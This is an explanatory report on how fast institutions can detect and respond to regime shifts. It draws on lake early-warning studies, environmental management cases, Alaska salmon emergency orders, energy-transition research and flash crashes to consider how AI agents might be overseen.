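This is the best evidence that a warning signal can work in practice, but it comes from one halt in one lake, and the comparison lake only approximates what would have happened in Peter Lake without the halt. Two weeks were enough because the researchers had set the limits in advance and controlled the nutrient supply themselves, so the decision took almost no time. A lake manager who first had to persuade the farmers upstream would have acted too late. Pace himself said that reducing nutrients from the start would be better than relying on warnings.

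### Records from lakes and stock markets

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the signals on long plankton records from nine lakes in several parts of the world. Managers are more likely to have records like these than a reference lake or a sensor that reads every five minutes. The researchers first checked which of the abrupt changes in the records were critical transitions, meaning regime shifts that have a true threshold and hysteresis and that critical slowing down should precede. Of the 18 series they examined, total plant plankton and total animal plankton for each lake, only four contained a critical transition. In Lake Mendota, which earlier research lists as having had a regime shift, the animal plankton changed abruptly but did not meet the criteria.

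Most of the indicators that O'Brien and colleagues tested on lakes did no better than chance at predicting change. Indicators that combined several species did slightly better than those that used one, and a recent machine-learning model did poorly. Even these results overstate how well the indicators work, because the researchers had chosen the data processing that made correct predictions most likely in the lakes that did change.

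The signals may have performed poorly because most real shifts are the wrong kind for them, or because the data were too sparse. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review by Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), gives 30 to 50 observations as the minimum for a single window. The usable lake records had a median length of 17 years, so a series of annual values would fill about half of one window. The sensors in Peter Lake took 50 readings in about four hours. O'Brien and colleagues have therefore shown that the signals are of little use with the monitoring that most lakes get, but they have not refuted the theory.

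*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) tested for warning signs in daily closing prices from three American and two European stock markets before crashes that included those of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. Autocorrelation did not rise consistently before any of the crashes, but variance did rise, strongly in most cases. Minute-by-minute prices, where available, gave similar results, so the lack of a consistent rise in autocorrelation was probably not due to sampling too slowly.

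Guttal and colleagues infer that the disturbances grew until one was large enough to push the market into a different state, even though the market was not close to a threshold. If so, rising variance could still serve as a warning. They tested this on 115 years of the Dow Jones index and found 16 periods in which variability rose strongly. Five came before the four great crashes, four came before smaller crises, and seven were followed by neither. This count is a little generous, because it includes a rise that ended in May 1927 as a warning of the crash of October 1929. The notice ranged from three months to five years, so a regulator who saw the signal would not have known whether to act within months or years.

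### Which shifts give no signal

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes attribute these mixed results to differences in what causes the shifts. Critical slowing down precedes shifts in which a slow change erodes the stability of the present state. It does not precede the three other kinds they list. A large shock, such as a single extreme heatwave on a coral reef, can move a system straight into another state. Random noise can do the same by chance. In a rate-induced transition, conditions change too fast for the system to keep up with its stable state. That state remains stable throughout, so the system's recovery from small disturbances need not slow down.

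Rate-induced transitions matter most for institutions that adapt slowly. The model of Vasconcelos and colleagues is a partial exception, because its healthy state weakens before it vanishes. An observer might therefore see the system recover somewhat more slowly from disturbances, if conditions change gradually compared with that recovery.

A rise in the indicators can also be a false alarm. More variable weather raises the variance of everything in a lake, whether or not a threshold is near. A new sensor with a different margin of error can create a trend by itself. Some systems speed up before a shift, so variance and autocorrelation fall instead of rising. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes conclude that people should treat the indicators as evidence about the probability of trouble, because a signal of instability does not show when a shift will happen. They call the theory promising but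 say the work of turning it into usable forecasts is incomplete.

### Warning signals in fast systems

A population of software agents can generate more readings in a minute than a lake survey does in a century. But Batt and colleagues found that the autocorrelation signal in Peter Lake looked similar whether they analysed the readings at five-minute intervals or averaged them over longer ones. People designing a monitoring system therefore don't have to find exactly the right interval. The finding also suggests that reading a sensor more often does not by itself produce an earlier warning.

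There is a mathematical reason for this. Readings taken close together are nearly copies of one another, so what counts is how many recovery times the observer has watched. For the simple model above, even continuous measurement leaves a typical error in the estimated rate of recovery of:

relative error ≈ √(2 × recovery time ÷ observation time)

An observer has to watch the system for 50 recovery times to get the error down to 20%. With an autocorrelation of 0.9, 50 readings cover only about five recovery times, and the error is over 60%. A window of 50 readings is therefore a bare minimum.

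Suppose a population of trading or purchasing agents settles within about an hour of a small disturbance. Measuring its recovery rate to within 20% would then take about 50 hours, during which nothing else important could change. If the population behaved like the lake equation, in which the recovery time doubles only in the last 3.5% of the approach to the threshold, the whole approach would have to take at least two months for the measurement to fit into that last stretch. The approach could be that slow if, for example, people gradually handed more of a market over to agents. But a developer can replace the model behind all of the agents overnight, which would invalidate the earlier readings and act as a shock. And if the agents reached the threshold within an afternoon, there would not be enough time to make the measurement.

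Agents have one advantage over lakes, because many separate groups of them can exist. Watching fifty independent groups for one hour would give roughly as much information as watching one group for fifty hours. Ecologists do something similar when they compare many places at one time. In *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) found that spatial statistics changed before a bloom that researchers had induced, but not in an unfertilised lake. The gain would be smaller for agents that run on the same model, because one disturbance could affect all of them in the same way at the same time.

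All of these tests used lakes, simulated ecosystems or stock indices, and none used a population of AI agents. It is still unclear whether such a population has a stable resting point, or whether its recovery from disturbances would slow before it left that point. An experiment modeled on Peter Lake would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could run two copies of a simulated market, slowly raise the share of agents in one of them, and fix in advance the reading at which they would stop. They could also disturb the market slightly at regular intervals and time its recovery, which is hard to do with a lake. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend direct estimates like these because changes in background noise distort them less than they distort the variance.

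## What environmental case studies show about the speed of institutional learning

Unlike Peter Lake, most wetlands and reefs have many users and several authorities, and somebody has to persuade them before anything changes. Three much-studied cases show roughly how long that takes.

| Case | First warnings | Shared diagnosis | New arrangement | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kristianstad wetlands, Sweden | 1980s | By 1989 | 1989 | Wading birds rose 59% in seven years, then declined |
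| Great Barrier Reef, Australia | 1960s and 1970s | Late 1990s | 2004 | More coral trout on newly protected reefs within two years |
| Everglades, Florida | By 1988 | Partial, by 2000 | 2000 | Better water flow by 2024, but too much phosphorus in 2026 |

### Kristianstad: quick cooperation, uncertain benefit

Farmers around the Swedish town of Kristianstad have mown and grazed its flooded meadows for centuries, which keeps the grass short enough for wading birds to nest. In the 1980s, people from several local organisations noticed that bird numbers were falling, the lakes were becoming overgrown and farmers were using the meadows less. Olsson, Schultz and colleagues write in *Social networks for ecosystem management* that these people formed a network because they expected a crisis. One of them gathered what the others knew, drew up goals for the whole area and won over a leading local politician.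 In 1989 the municipality set up a small office, the Ecomuseum, to coordinate the work.

The office had three core staff and no power to make or enforce rules. It started with already interested farmers and relied on their neighbours to follow. This took years, but it made later problems quicker to handle. When cranes began to damage crops, the office met local birdwatchers on 8 October 1997, and by 1 December it had a working group that included three farmers. In 1998 the group spread grain to lure the cranes away from the crops. The cranes ignored it, so the group began putting grain wherever they landed. This adaptive management took a season or two, among people who already trusted the office.

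The birds the meadows were meant to help did less well. *Wet Grasslands as a Green Infrastructure for Ecological Sustainability* (2016) reports that wader numbers rose by 59% over seven years and then fell. Dunlins stopped breeding in the area, and ruffs bred only sporadically. To find out why, the researchers compared Kristianstad with Östergötland, another Swedish landscape where people managed wet meadows for waders, but where numbers were stable. They put chicken eggs in artificial nests on the ground in both places. Within ten days, predators and other hazards had destroyed 95% of the nests in Kristianstad and 36% in Östergötland.

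Crows and other predators may therefore be part of the problem, although the researchers suspect that wider landscape changes brought them in. They also picked Östergötland because its birds were doing well, and they tested the nests in only one season. Ten wader species were declining by 3.5% a year across southern Sweden between 1998 and 2012, so Kristianstad's birds might have done worse without the office. The case is good evidence that a small organisation can get people to cooperate within a decade, but weak evidence that their cooperation saved the birds.

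### The Great Barrier Reef: six years, after a quarter of a century

Australia created the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park in 1975 and an agency to run it in 1976. The agency's first zoning plans, completed in the 1980s, banned fishing in about 5% of the park. Evidence of damage from fishing, sediment and starfish outbreaks accumulated over the following years. In the summer of 1997–98, unusually warm water bleached large parts of the reef. Olsson, Folke and Hughes (2008) call this bleaching a "rude wake-up call" in *Navigating the transition to ecosystem-based management of the Great Barrier Reef, Australia*.

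The agency began a complete rezoning in 1998. Scientists spent the first year or so combining about 40 data sets into a map of 70 kinds of habitat. Formal consultation began in May 2002 and drew 10,190 written submissions. A draft plan drew 21,500 more, and the agency had to set up what its staff called a "factory" to process them. The final plan banned fishing in 33% of the park, including at least a fifth of every habitat type, and became law in July 2004.

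Deliberation explains only part of those six years, because much of the time went into mapping and informal preparation. The agency then hurried the last stage, apparently because it faced a deadline that nobody could move. Its chair calculated that the plan needed 15 sitting days in Parliament and that missing the Christmas recess would push it into a federal election, so the agency submitted it in December 2003.

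The agency could work this quickly because it already had a legal duty to zone the park, a 1979 agreement with the state of Queensland and long-standing relations with scientists. It covered the programme's costs by reassigning its own staff. A new agency responding to the same bleaching would first have had to build all this. The six years cover only the last step, so they understate how long the whole process took when people cite the reef as an example of rapid transformation.

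Russ and colleagues (2008), in *Rapid increase in fish numbers follows creation of world's largest marine reserve network*, found that within two years coral trout were denser on newly protected reefs than on fished ones. But the bleaching that had made the programme urgent was caused by warm water, which a fishing ban does not prevent. The agency hoped that healthier reefs would recover better from heat. Mass bleaching has returned several times since. The crisis created an opportunity for a reform that the agency knew how to carry out, but that reform addressed only some of the causes of damage.

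### The Everglades: a diagnosis without a settlement

In *Adaptive management and adaptive governance in the everglades ecosystem*, Gunderson and Light (2006) describe how, for most of a century, floods, droughts and later ecological emergencies in southern Florida each led to another engineering project that extended control over the water. People repeatedly reorganised the institutions as their goals changed. This is mostly single-loop learning, since people responded to each failure of control with more control. In *Escaping a rigidity trap*, Gunderson, Garmestani and colleagues conclude that the Everglades seem to be in a rigidity trap, meaning that the system is too tightly organised to change even when it is doing badly.

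The federal government sued Florida's water authorities in 1988 over phosphorus running off farmland into the Everglades. In 2000 the federal and state governments agreed on a restoration plan with 68 projects over 30 to 40 years. A committee of independent scientists has reviewed progress every two years since 2004, which is the kind of regular outside check that adaptive management calls for.

Some of the delay came from conflicts over land. For decades, the need to protect one settlement from flooding blocked every attempt to restore the old flow of water into part of Everglades National Park. Engineers eventually built barriers that keep water from seeping toward the settlement. According to the National Academies' *Progress Toward Restoring the Everglades* (2024), flood control there has not restricted the flow since the 2022 water year. Earlier and better warnings about the park would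 not have helped much, because the residents would have kept objecting until somebody protected their homes.

Florida's effort to remove phosphorus from farm water is a similar case. The state has built about 60,000 acres of artificial wetlands to clean the water, but in both 2022 and 2024 only one of the wetland complexes met the legal limit. WGCU's *Pollution persists in Everglades despite 40-year restoration effort* (2026) reports a claim by the advocacy group Friends of the Everglades that none of the complexes was on course to comply when a new standard took effect in May 2026. The state replied that pollution was nearly within limits. The group praises the state for learning how to build and run the wetlands, and blames the shortfall on a lack of land to treat the water from 400,000 acres of sugarcane. If the group is right, the engineers have learned what to do, and the obstacle is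 deciding who gives up the land.

The delay also holds up other parts of the plan. A large reservoir is due for completion in 2029, but it cannot operate at full capacity until the wetlands have complied for at least five years. Even if they had all complied from May 2026, the reservoir could not operate at full capacity until 2031.

WUSF's *The pace of Everglades restoration has accelerated. But is it working?* (2026) reports that seven projects were complete and work had sped up by October 2026, when scientists published their latest review of the restoration. The review also found that agencies had not analysed the benefits consistently, which made it harder to learn from them. WGCU's *Assessment of the Everglades Restoration find some things going well* (2026) adds that successive water plans had failed an endangered sparrow and that the committee wanted emergency steps to protect it.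 In 2024, the National Academies had complained that results were hard to find and that no central system reported them. Twenty-six years into the plan, people were taking many measurements but had still not organised them well enough to learn from them.

### How typical these cases are

Few projects get as far as the Everglades did in publishing results. *Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate et al., 2013) found 1,336 articles on biodiversity and ecosystem management, of which only 61 claimed to put adaptive management into practice. Those 61 articles described 54 projects. Adaptive management is meant to learn from measured results, but only 13 of the projects, about a quarter, had published monitoring data to support them. Even these 13 varied widely in whether they compared alternative policies or kept monitoring going, and most projects were short. Some managers probably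 learn without publishing anything.

Adaptive governance is harder to evaluate because it has no single procedure to check. *Adaptive governance good practice* (Sharma-Wallace et al., 2018) reviewed empirical studies and identified practices associated with success, such as collaboration across levels, leadership, monitoring and building trust. *A decade of adaptive governance scholarship* (Chaffin, Gosnell and Cosens, 2014) listed the role of crises among the field's unsettled questions. The three cases are consistent with that uncertainty, since governance changed before a crisis in Kristianstad and after one at the reef, while a series of crises in Florida further entrenched the existing approach.

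The choice of cases may also make the approach look better than it is. Researchers studied Kristianstad because it looked like a success. On the reef, Olsson and colleagues interviewed 22 people involved in the rezoning, found some of them through the others, and asked them to name the key individuals. They concluded that leadership was important. It may well have been, but people asked to name key individuals will name leaders whether or not leadership made the difference. To test this, researchers would need to look at agencies that had equally capable leaders and failed. Researchers seldom study such agencies, and a failed network may leave nobody to interview.

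The timelines in these case studies are more reliable than the explanations, because laws and meetings have dates. The timelines suggest that a new arrangement takes from several years to decades, and less if the relationships and legal powers already exist. That is much too slow for a technology whose capabilities change within months. But in all three cases people were redesigning an institution, and an existing institution can act much faster.

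### Alaska's salmon: rules in years, orders in hours

Alaska manages its salmon fisheries at two levels. The slow level is the Board of Fisheries, whose seven members the governor appoints and the legislature confirms. It decides who may fish, where and with what gear, and normally reconsiders each region's rules every three years, after public hearings. State biologists set most of the targets for how many salmon should get past the nets and spawn. The target for sockeye salmon in the Kvichak River, which flows into Bristol Bay, is between 2 and 10 million fish.

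Local managers then open and close fishing to meet those targets. Section 16.05.060 of Alaska's statutes lets the head of the state's fish and game department, or a delegate, "summarily" open or close a season or an area by emergency order. The order has the force of law as soon as the official announces it in the field. Nobody has to hold a hearing first, because those on who gets the fish have already taken place.

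The managers need to know how many salmon are getting past the nets. On several Bristol Bay rivers, observers stand on towers and count the passing fish for ten minutes of every hour, then multiply by six. Salmon can take a day or more to swim from the nets to a tower, so the managers also use catch reports and a test fishery that meets the run about a week before it arrives. They keep the boats in port if too few fish are passing and allow more hours of fishing if there are plenty.

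In 2022, about 79 million sockeye returned to Bristol Bay, a record. Boats caught about 60 million of them, which left about 19 million to spawn. Most of the run passes within about six weeks, so the catch averaged roughly 1.4 million fish a day. A closure that came a week late would have affected about 10 million fish, about half the number that spawned that year. A board that met every three years, or even every week, could not have managed this fishery directly.

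The arrangement works well in Bristol Bay partly because the target is a number of fish, which people can count while there is still time to act. A closure also reliably stops the harm, because the boats work in small districts near the river mouths, where officers can see them, and the remaining fish continue upstream once the nets are out of the water. After the season ends, managers have most of a year to compare their decisions with the results, and the next run will behave much like the last.

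The Yukon River had all of this in place in 2021, but closing the fishery no longer solved the problem. About 150,000 summer chum salmon returned, when the target was at least 500,000. Managers closed the fishing, including fishing for food by communities along the river, as quickly as managers did in Bristol Bay. The closures probably saved some of the remaining fish, but the run still fell far short because most of the fish had never come back from the sea.

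### Closing the sea for one whale

Canada has a similar scheme for North Atlantic right whales, which can drown or suffer fatal injuries in the ropes of crab and lobster traps. After people found 12 of the whales dead in Canadian waters in 2017, the fisheries department began closing areas in response to individual sightings. When aircraft, boats or underwater microphones detect a whale in certain waters, the department closes the area around it to these traps for 15 days, and it can extend the closure if whales are still there. Crews get some time to haul in their traps.

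Whales are much harder to count than salmon. A survey aircraft can miss a whale that is underwater, so the department cannot wait for a total and treats one whale as enough to close an area. This makes the decision quick, but it also closes some areas that the whale has already left, and fishers bear the loss.

No dead right whales were found in Canadian waters in 2018, but nine were found in 2019, several of them struck by ships. Because the population is only a few hundred, deaths vary a lot from year to year by chance, so two seasons can't show how well the fishing closures worked. The closures also didn't address ship strikes, which Canada had to handle with separate speed limits.

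### What AI agents lack

Some AI agents would be easier to manage than salmon fisheries. A company that uses an agent to buy supplies can set a single spending cap, log every purchase, and stop further purchases by cutting off the agent's access to the bank account. The log is more complete than a count of salmon from a tower. People can take their time agreeing on the cap and leave somebody on duty to enforce it.

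It is hard to find a number that serves the same purpose as the spawning target for an agent with a broader task, which might include writing software, sending messages and searching other people's computers. Its operator can count all of these actions within seconds, but the count doesn't measure harm, because one message in a million may give away a password. People who want to misuse an agent also have a reason to make its actions look ordinary, whereas salmon don't change how they swim to evade the observers.

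Whether stopping the agent stops the harm depends on where it runs and what it has already done. An operator can shut down an agent on its own servers but not copies that strangers run from published model files, and a shutdown does not retrieve data the agent has already sent out. These cases resemble the Yukon more than Bristol Bay, because a quick order to stop would address only part of the problem.

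An emergency order takes hours, which is also too slow for many agents. A human manager with delegated powers can keep up with harm that builds over a day, such as a slow rise in fraudulent purchases. When an agent can do harm in a few steps, people would have to delegate the decision to a mechanism, like the circuit breakers on stock exchanges, and specify in advance what should trigger it.

The review may be the hardest part to copy. Alaska's managers have a long winter with no salmon runs in which to revise their rules, and the salmon will have hardly changed when the new rules apply. AI agents have no such break, and a developer may replace the underlying model several times within one of the board's three-year cycles. An operator could create a similar break by limiting each new model to certain tasks until people had reviewed how the previous model behaved. That would give the slow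 level time to catch up, but only if the developer was willing, or required, to wait.

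## How long changes of socio-technical regime have taken

Alaska's fishery managers work within existing rules. Transition theory studies larger changes, in which a whole sector adopts a new technology along with new firms, laws and habits. Here a "regime" means a sector's technology, firms, laws and habits, not a physical state like a lake's. Sales figures or shipping registers exist for many of these changes, so researchers can measure how long they took, although they disagree about how.

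### How steam replaced sail

The multi-level perspective explains a transition by what happens at the same time in niches, the regime and the landscape. Geels (2001) uses shipping between 1780 and 1900 as an example in *Technological transitions as evolutionary reconfiguration processes*, a conference paper he published in a journal the next year.

A new technology starts in a niche because it can't yet compete. From the late 1780s, British engineers tried steamboats as tugs for sailing ships in canals and ports. The boats worked, but people doubted they would ever make money. Robert Fulton opened the first real market for them in 1807 with a passenger service on the Hudson River, running at about five miles an hour against the current. Steamboats spread to other American rivers, partly because the roads were bad, and mail subsidies later helped them expand to ocean routes. Each niche gave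 the builders money and experience they could use in the next one.

Steamships were hard to introduce because the existing shipping regime was organised around sail. A typical owner was a captain with one ship. Carpenters built by intuition, dockers unloaded by hand, and British tonnage laws and protected colonial trade rewarded slow ships with big holds. Steamships needed coal depots, larger ports, engineers and more money than one captain could raise. The early tugs avoided some of these obstacles by making sailing ships more useful rather than competing with them.

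Sailing ships also had problems that could not be fixed. A letter between America and London typically took two months each way, so a merchant needed at least four months to respond to a change in prices. As trade grew, more customers would pay for ships that arrived on time. Steamships made up 4.7% of British registered tonnage in 1850, 16.6% in 1869 and 51% in 1883. By 1900, companies ran whole fleets from central offices by telegraph. Geels chose this case to illustrate his perspective, so it does not test the theory.

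### Pathways

Geels and Schot (2007), in *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways*, responded to critics who thought the perspective made every transition start from a niche. In their account, much depends on whether an alternative is ready when outside pressure arrives, and on whether it competes with the regime or can be added to it. Without outside pressure, the regime carries on and improves in small steps. With it, a transition can follow one of four pathways:

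- Transformation: moderate pressure arrives before an alternative is ready, and the established organisations change course themselves. Dutch doctors linked filth to disease in the 1850s, but The Hague got sewers only in 1893 and Amsterdam in 1914.
- De-alignment and re-alignment: large, sudden pressure breaks up the regime before there is a clear replacement, and several technologies compete for its place. Electric trams, bicycles and three kinds of car competed to succeed the horse in American cities.
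- Technological substitution: the pressure arrives when an alternative is ready, and the alternative takes over.
- Reconfiguration: the regime absorbs new components to solve local problems, and these gradually change how the whole system fits together.

Electric trams went from 16% of American street railways in 1890 to 97% in 1902, and later lost their passengers to the car. Geels and Schot count this sequence as a mixture of pathways.

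They also suggest four signs that a technology is ready to break through: its designers have settled on a dominant design, powerful organisations support it, people expect its price and performance to keep improving, and it has more than about 5% of the market. For the car, the dominant design was the Model T Ford of 1908.

Geels and Schot leave out of their pathways "hyperturbulence", a rapid series of small, fast disturbances, which they think may occur in markets but is unlikely in the landscape. Leaving it out may be reasonable for wars and oil prices, but it is the kind of change that most resembles frequent releases of new AI models.

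### Steering a transition

Jan Rotmans, René Kemp and Marjolein van Asselt proposed transition management in 2001 as a way for governments to guide transitions without trying to control them, and Derk Loorbach developed the method further in a 2010 article. A varied group of people meets in a "transition arena" to agree on what is wrong with the present system and draw up several visions of a better one, looking one to three generations ahead. They then work backwards from the visions to interim goals and set up experiments, which they use to revise both the goals and the visions. The Dutch government adopted the approach for its energy system in the early 2000s.

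The visions cover about 30 years and the experiments last up to five. A 30-year vision can remain useful despite rapid technical change if it describes what people want, such as hospitals in which a named person is responsible for each diagnosis. A five-year experiment with one AI system is less robust, because the developer may withdraw the system before the results come in.

Geels and Schot doubt that anyone plans a transition from the outset. They think different groups align their visions and activities along the way. If so, a transition arena may help people agree sooner, but it can't set a timetable for the transition.

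### The dispute over speed

Many energy researchers think that transitions take decades or even centuries. Sovacool (2016), in *The history and politics of energy transitions*, collected ten that were much faster. In most of them, a fuel or device went from 1% to 25% of its market in one to 16 years. In Indonesia, the number of stoves burning liquefied petroleum gas rose from 3 million to 43.3 million between 2007 and 2009, because the government gave them away and cut the subsidy on kerosene. Sovacool says the ten cases affected almost a billion people, and by his figures about five-sixths of them were people in China and Indonesia who got a better stove.

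Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, replied to a companion article in which Sovacool made the same case. One of their objections was that he counted sales, a flow, rather than the stock of cars on the road, which changes much more slowly. In Brazil, cars that run on any mixture of petrol and ethanol went from 17% of new sales in 2004 to 90% in 2009. But in 2010 they were still only 40% of registered cars, and ethanol supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport. Similarly, American carmakers fitted catalytic converters to all new cars within a year, but it took ten years for 80% of the cars on the road to have one.

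Grubler and colleagues also point out that studies of slow transitions usually measure up to a 50% share, while Sovacool stopped at 25%. They say this halved his durations, so they double them. Doubling is too much if market shares follow a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve they use. On such a curve, the time between two shares is proportional to the difference in ln[s/(1 − s)], where s is the share. The difference is 3.5 between 1% and 25%, and 4.6 between 1% and 50%, so the durations should be multiplied by about 1.3.

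Natural gas in the Netherlands fits the smaller multiplier, 1.3. Sovacool gives ten years for its rise to 25% of the country's energy supply. Multiplying that by 1.3 gives 13 years to reach half, and doubling it gives 20. Gas actually took 12 years, rising from less than 2% in 1959 to 50% in 1971. Air conditioning in America falls between the two multipliers. It took 16 years to reach 25% of households and about 26 to reach half of single-family homes, so real curves are not exactly logistic.

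The mistake does not make Sovacool's comparison valid, though. Grubler and colleagues leave out Kuwait, which they consider too small, and the Brazilian cars. With the smaller correction, the other eight cases took about 4 to 21 years, while the phase-out of coal in western European economies took 47 to 69 years.

The choice of starting date makes an even larger difference:

| Change | End point | Years from a late start | Years from an early start |
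|---|---|---|---|
| British steamships | 51% of tonnage in 1883 | 33, from 1850, when steam had 4.7% | 76, from Fulton's service in 1807 |
| American air conditioning | 25% of households in 1963 | 16, from cheap window units in 1947 | 61, from the first modern system in 1902 |
| French nuclear power | Almost 40% of electricity in 1982 | 8, from the government's building plan of 1974 | 37, from the founding of the atomic energy commission in 1945 |

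Sovacool himself concedes that Brazil's transition to flex-fuel cars took anywhere from one year to more than eight decades, depending on where one starts. His entry for France lists the years 1974 to 1982 but a duration of 11 years, so it seems to use two starting dates. AI has the same problem, since its transition looks far quicker when measured from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 than from the first neural networks in the 1950s.

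Grubler and colleagues think that measuring a transition from a late start date leaves out the formative phase, when people test a technology and adapt it to its market. In a study of 16 energy technologies that they cite, this phase lasted 22 years on average. It was relatively short for nuclear power plants and jet aircraft, which had military customers around the Second World War who cared little about price. Places that adopt a technology later can move faster because others have already tested and adapted it. Regulators may also move faster if they can copy a rule that has worked elsewhere, but these studies measured technologies.

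The two sides end up close to agreement. Sovacool holds that both views are partly right. Grubler and colleagues accept that single technologies can change fast in particular places, but deny that such cases predict how quickly a whole system can change.

### What carries over to AI

Much of this applies to AI. A hospital that has trained its staff and rebuilt its records around one company's system will find it costly to switch, whatever regulators later learn about that system. Reformers also need allies. Dutch doctors had statistical evidence against cesspools from the 1850s, but reform sped up after they joined with engineers who could design an alternative. A crisis helps reformers only if they have something ready to put in place, so people who want outside inspectors at AI companies would do well to try this with a few companies before an accident makes it urgent.

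In the theory, a new regime forms around a technology that has settled. In America, fast-food restaurants, shopping malls on the edge of cities and drive-in cinemas grew up around the petrol car after it had beaten steam and electric cars. The de-alignment pathway allows for a long unsettled period, but it ends when one technology becomes dominant. An AI system may change several times within one policy cycle, so officials may finish a rule for a kind of system that few people still use.

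A settled technology can still improve. Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 to $360 between 1908 and 1916, and steamships grew much larger. But the direction of improvement had settled, so people could plan for it. They could plan in the same way for AI models that become cheaper and more accurate at the same tasks. When a model that used to answer questions starts sending messages and spending money, however, officials have to decide who is liable for what it does, which a rule about accurate answers doesn't cover.

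AI models that run on a company's own servers also lack the delay between introducing a new product and replacing the old ones in use. A carmaker that changes its design has to wait years for the old cars to wear out, and regulators can use that time to study the new ones. An AI company can switch all its users to a new model, or correct a fault for all of them, on the same day. This helps regulators who already know what changes to ask for, but gives the others less time to find out.

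### Two applications to AI

Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, extends the idea of a regime from one sector to the whole economy. Finance pays for infrastructure such as data centres, which makes capability possible, and capability may or may not lead to productivity. Expected productivity then attracts more finance. Herrera mainly worries that these parts move at different speeds. Investors may build data centres faster than companies learn to use them, or governments may respond only after everyone depends on them. He therefore wants governments to influence investment, access to computing power and public purchasing from the start, rather than wait to regulate the finished product.

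Herrera's account of where lock-in might come from is sensible, but it contains no evidence about timing. He says that his propositions are conceptual and that nobody has validated them empirically. His formula for productivity includes time, but without units or estimated values, so nobody could use it to tell whether a particular government is too slow. He also describes AI as an "emerging" regime, which leaves open whether it will settle into a stable one.

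CCSI's *Artificial Intelligence and Sustainability Transitions*, a report by a Columbia University research centre and Hitachi, includes a timetable. In the first two years, a United Nations scientific panel and a new technical laboratory would build shared knowledge and evaluate the most advanced models. In years two to four, governments would negotiate temporary restrictions on the riskiest research, with measurable criteria for lifting them. In years four to six, they would adopt a binding convention that sets core obligations and lets each country decide how to meet them. Altiorem's *Artificial intelligence and sustainability transitions*, a summary of the report, describes three layers in the governance framework: safeguards for single sectors, safeguards that cut across sectors, and global rules.

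Setting targets in a timetable does not show that anyone can meet them. One of Sovacool's cases suggests caution. In 2003 the government of Ontario promised to close its five coal-fired power stations by 2007, but it closed the last one in 2014. One government therefore took 11 years instead of four, and a worldwide convention on AI involves many more governments and more disagreement.

The order of the phases is also a problem, because the restrictions CCSI calls precautionary would come only after two years of building shared knowledge, during which the riskiest research could continue. The criteria for lifting restrictions are a better idea. They could stay useful through several generations of models if they specify a result, such as a model's failure to help testers design a weapon.

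### If only the institutions are slow

Transition theorists can reasonably answer the complaint that AI never settles by pointing out that a regime also includes rules, investments and habits, which can change slowly even when the machines change quickly. Grubler and colleagues report that American and Soviet railways each took 12 or 13 years to replace steam locomotives, measured as the time from a 10% to a 90% share. Improving the existing track took 26 or 27 years, building the networks took about four to five decades, and the whole transport infrastructure of each country took about 80 years. These times were similar even though the two countries were governed very differently. A company that changes its AI model every few months may likewise keep the same data centres, contracts and staff rules for years, and transition theory can help to explain why.

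The reply is right about what the theory can still study, but it offers regulators little reassurance. New locomotives could run on the old track under much the same rules. A new AI model may also fit into a company's existing software, but do things that the company's contracts and safety procedures were not written to cover. People have less time to notice this mismatch when the model is easier to install.

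The theory also doesn't deal with how fast systems act. It can help explain why a company hands its purchasing to software agents and why it would struggle to take the work back, but not how to stop a bad purchase in the second before an agent makes it.

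## What financial markets show about rules for machine-speed activity

Exchanges have dealt with harm that happens within seconds for longer than almost any other institution. By the late 2000s, trading programs were placing and cancelling orders in thousandths of a second, and exchanges recorded the price and time of nearly every trade. Researchers can use these records to study what happened when markets moved too fast for people to intervene, and how well the rules for such moments worked.

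### Crashes that end before anyone can react

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched stock prices from 2006 to 2011 for very short crashes and spikes. They defined a crash as a fall of more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, in which the price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up. A spike was the equivalent rise. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, roughly a dozen per trading day. For comparison, they report that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate.

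The sizes of the events that lasted longer than a second followed a power law, meaning that doubling the size of an event always makes it rarer by the same factor. Price changes over longer periods also follow this pattern. The pattern broke down when Johnson and colleagues included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. They conclude that below human reaction time the market becomes a different system, in which only machines set prices.

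Johnson and colleagues' explanation is crowding. In their model, each trader picks strategies that respond to the last m price movements, and there are 2^(m+1) possible strategies. If m is 3, there are 16 strategies, so among 100 programs about six would use each strategy and would buy or sell together. If m is 9, there are 1,024 strategies and little crowding. They argue that very fast programs have to be simple, which means a small m. Quadrupling the number of traders quadruples the size of price swings in a crowded market but only doubles it in a diverse one.

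Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blame market rules for these crashes. American rules protect the best price on display at each exchange, but not the next-best prices behind it. With an "intermarket sweep order", a trader can take the best prices everywhere and then keep selling at one exchange at worse and worse prices, even if better ones remain elsewhere. On 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. Of the 58 trades in the fall, the last 57 came from sweep orders.

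Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 such events from four very volatile months, using the same definition as Johnson and colleagues. They attributed 68% to sweep orders and 5% to automatic routing of orders between exchanges, and could not classify the rest. Traders can use sweep orders to buy as well as to sell, so these orders can produce both spikes and crashes. They are therefore not subject to the objection of Johnson and colleagues, who had doubted that a rule was responsible because spikes were as common as crashes and a rule about falling prices would produce only crashes.

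The two explanations may both be partly right. About 87% of the trades in these events came from sweep orders, far above their usual share of trading, but that could also happen if fast programs tend to use sweep orders and crowding makes them all sell at once. Neither team knew who had made the trades. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) extends earlier work on 2007 and 2008 to 2014 and 2021. It still mentions the behaviour of human traders as another possible mechanism, although trading was almost entirely automatic by 2021.

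Regulators would need different remedies for the two causes. Crowding comes from the combined behavior of many firms' programs, which no single firm can see or correct. If sweep orders are the main cause, regulators can spend a year rewriting one rule about orders, because the rule that allows the crashes stays in place even though each crash is over within 1.5 seconds.

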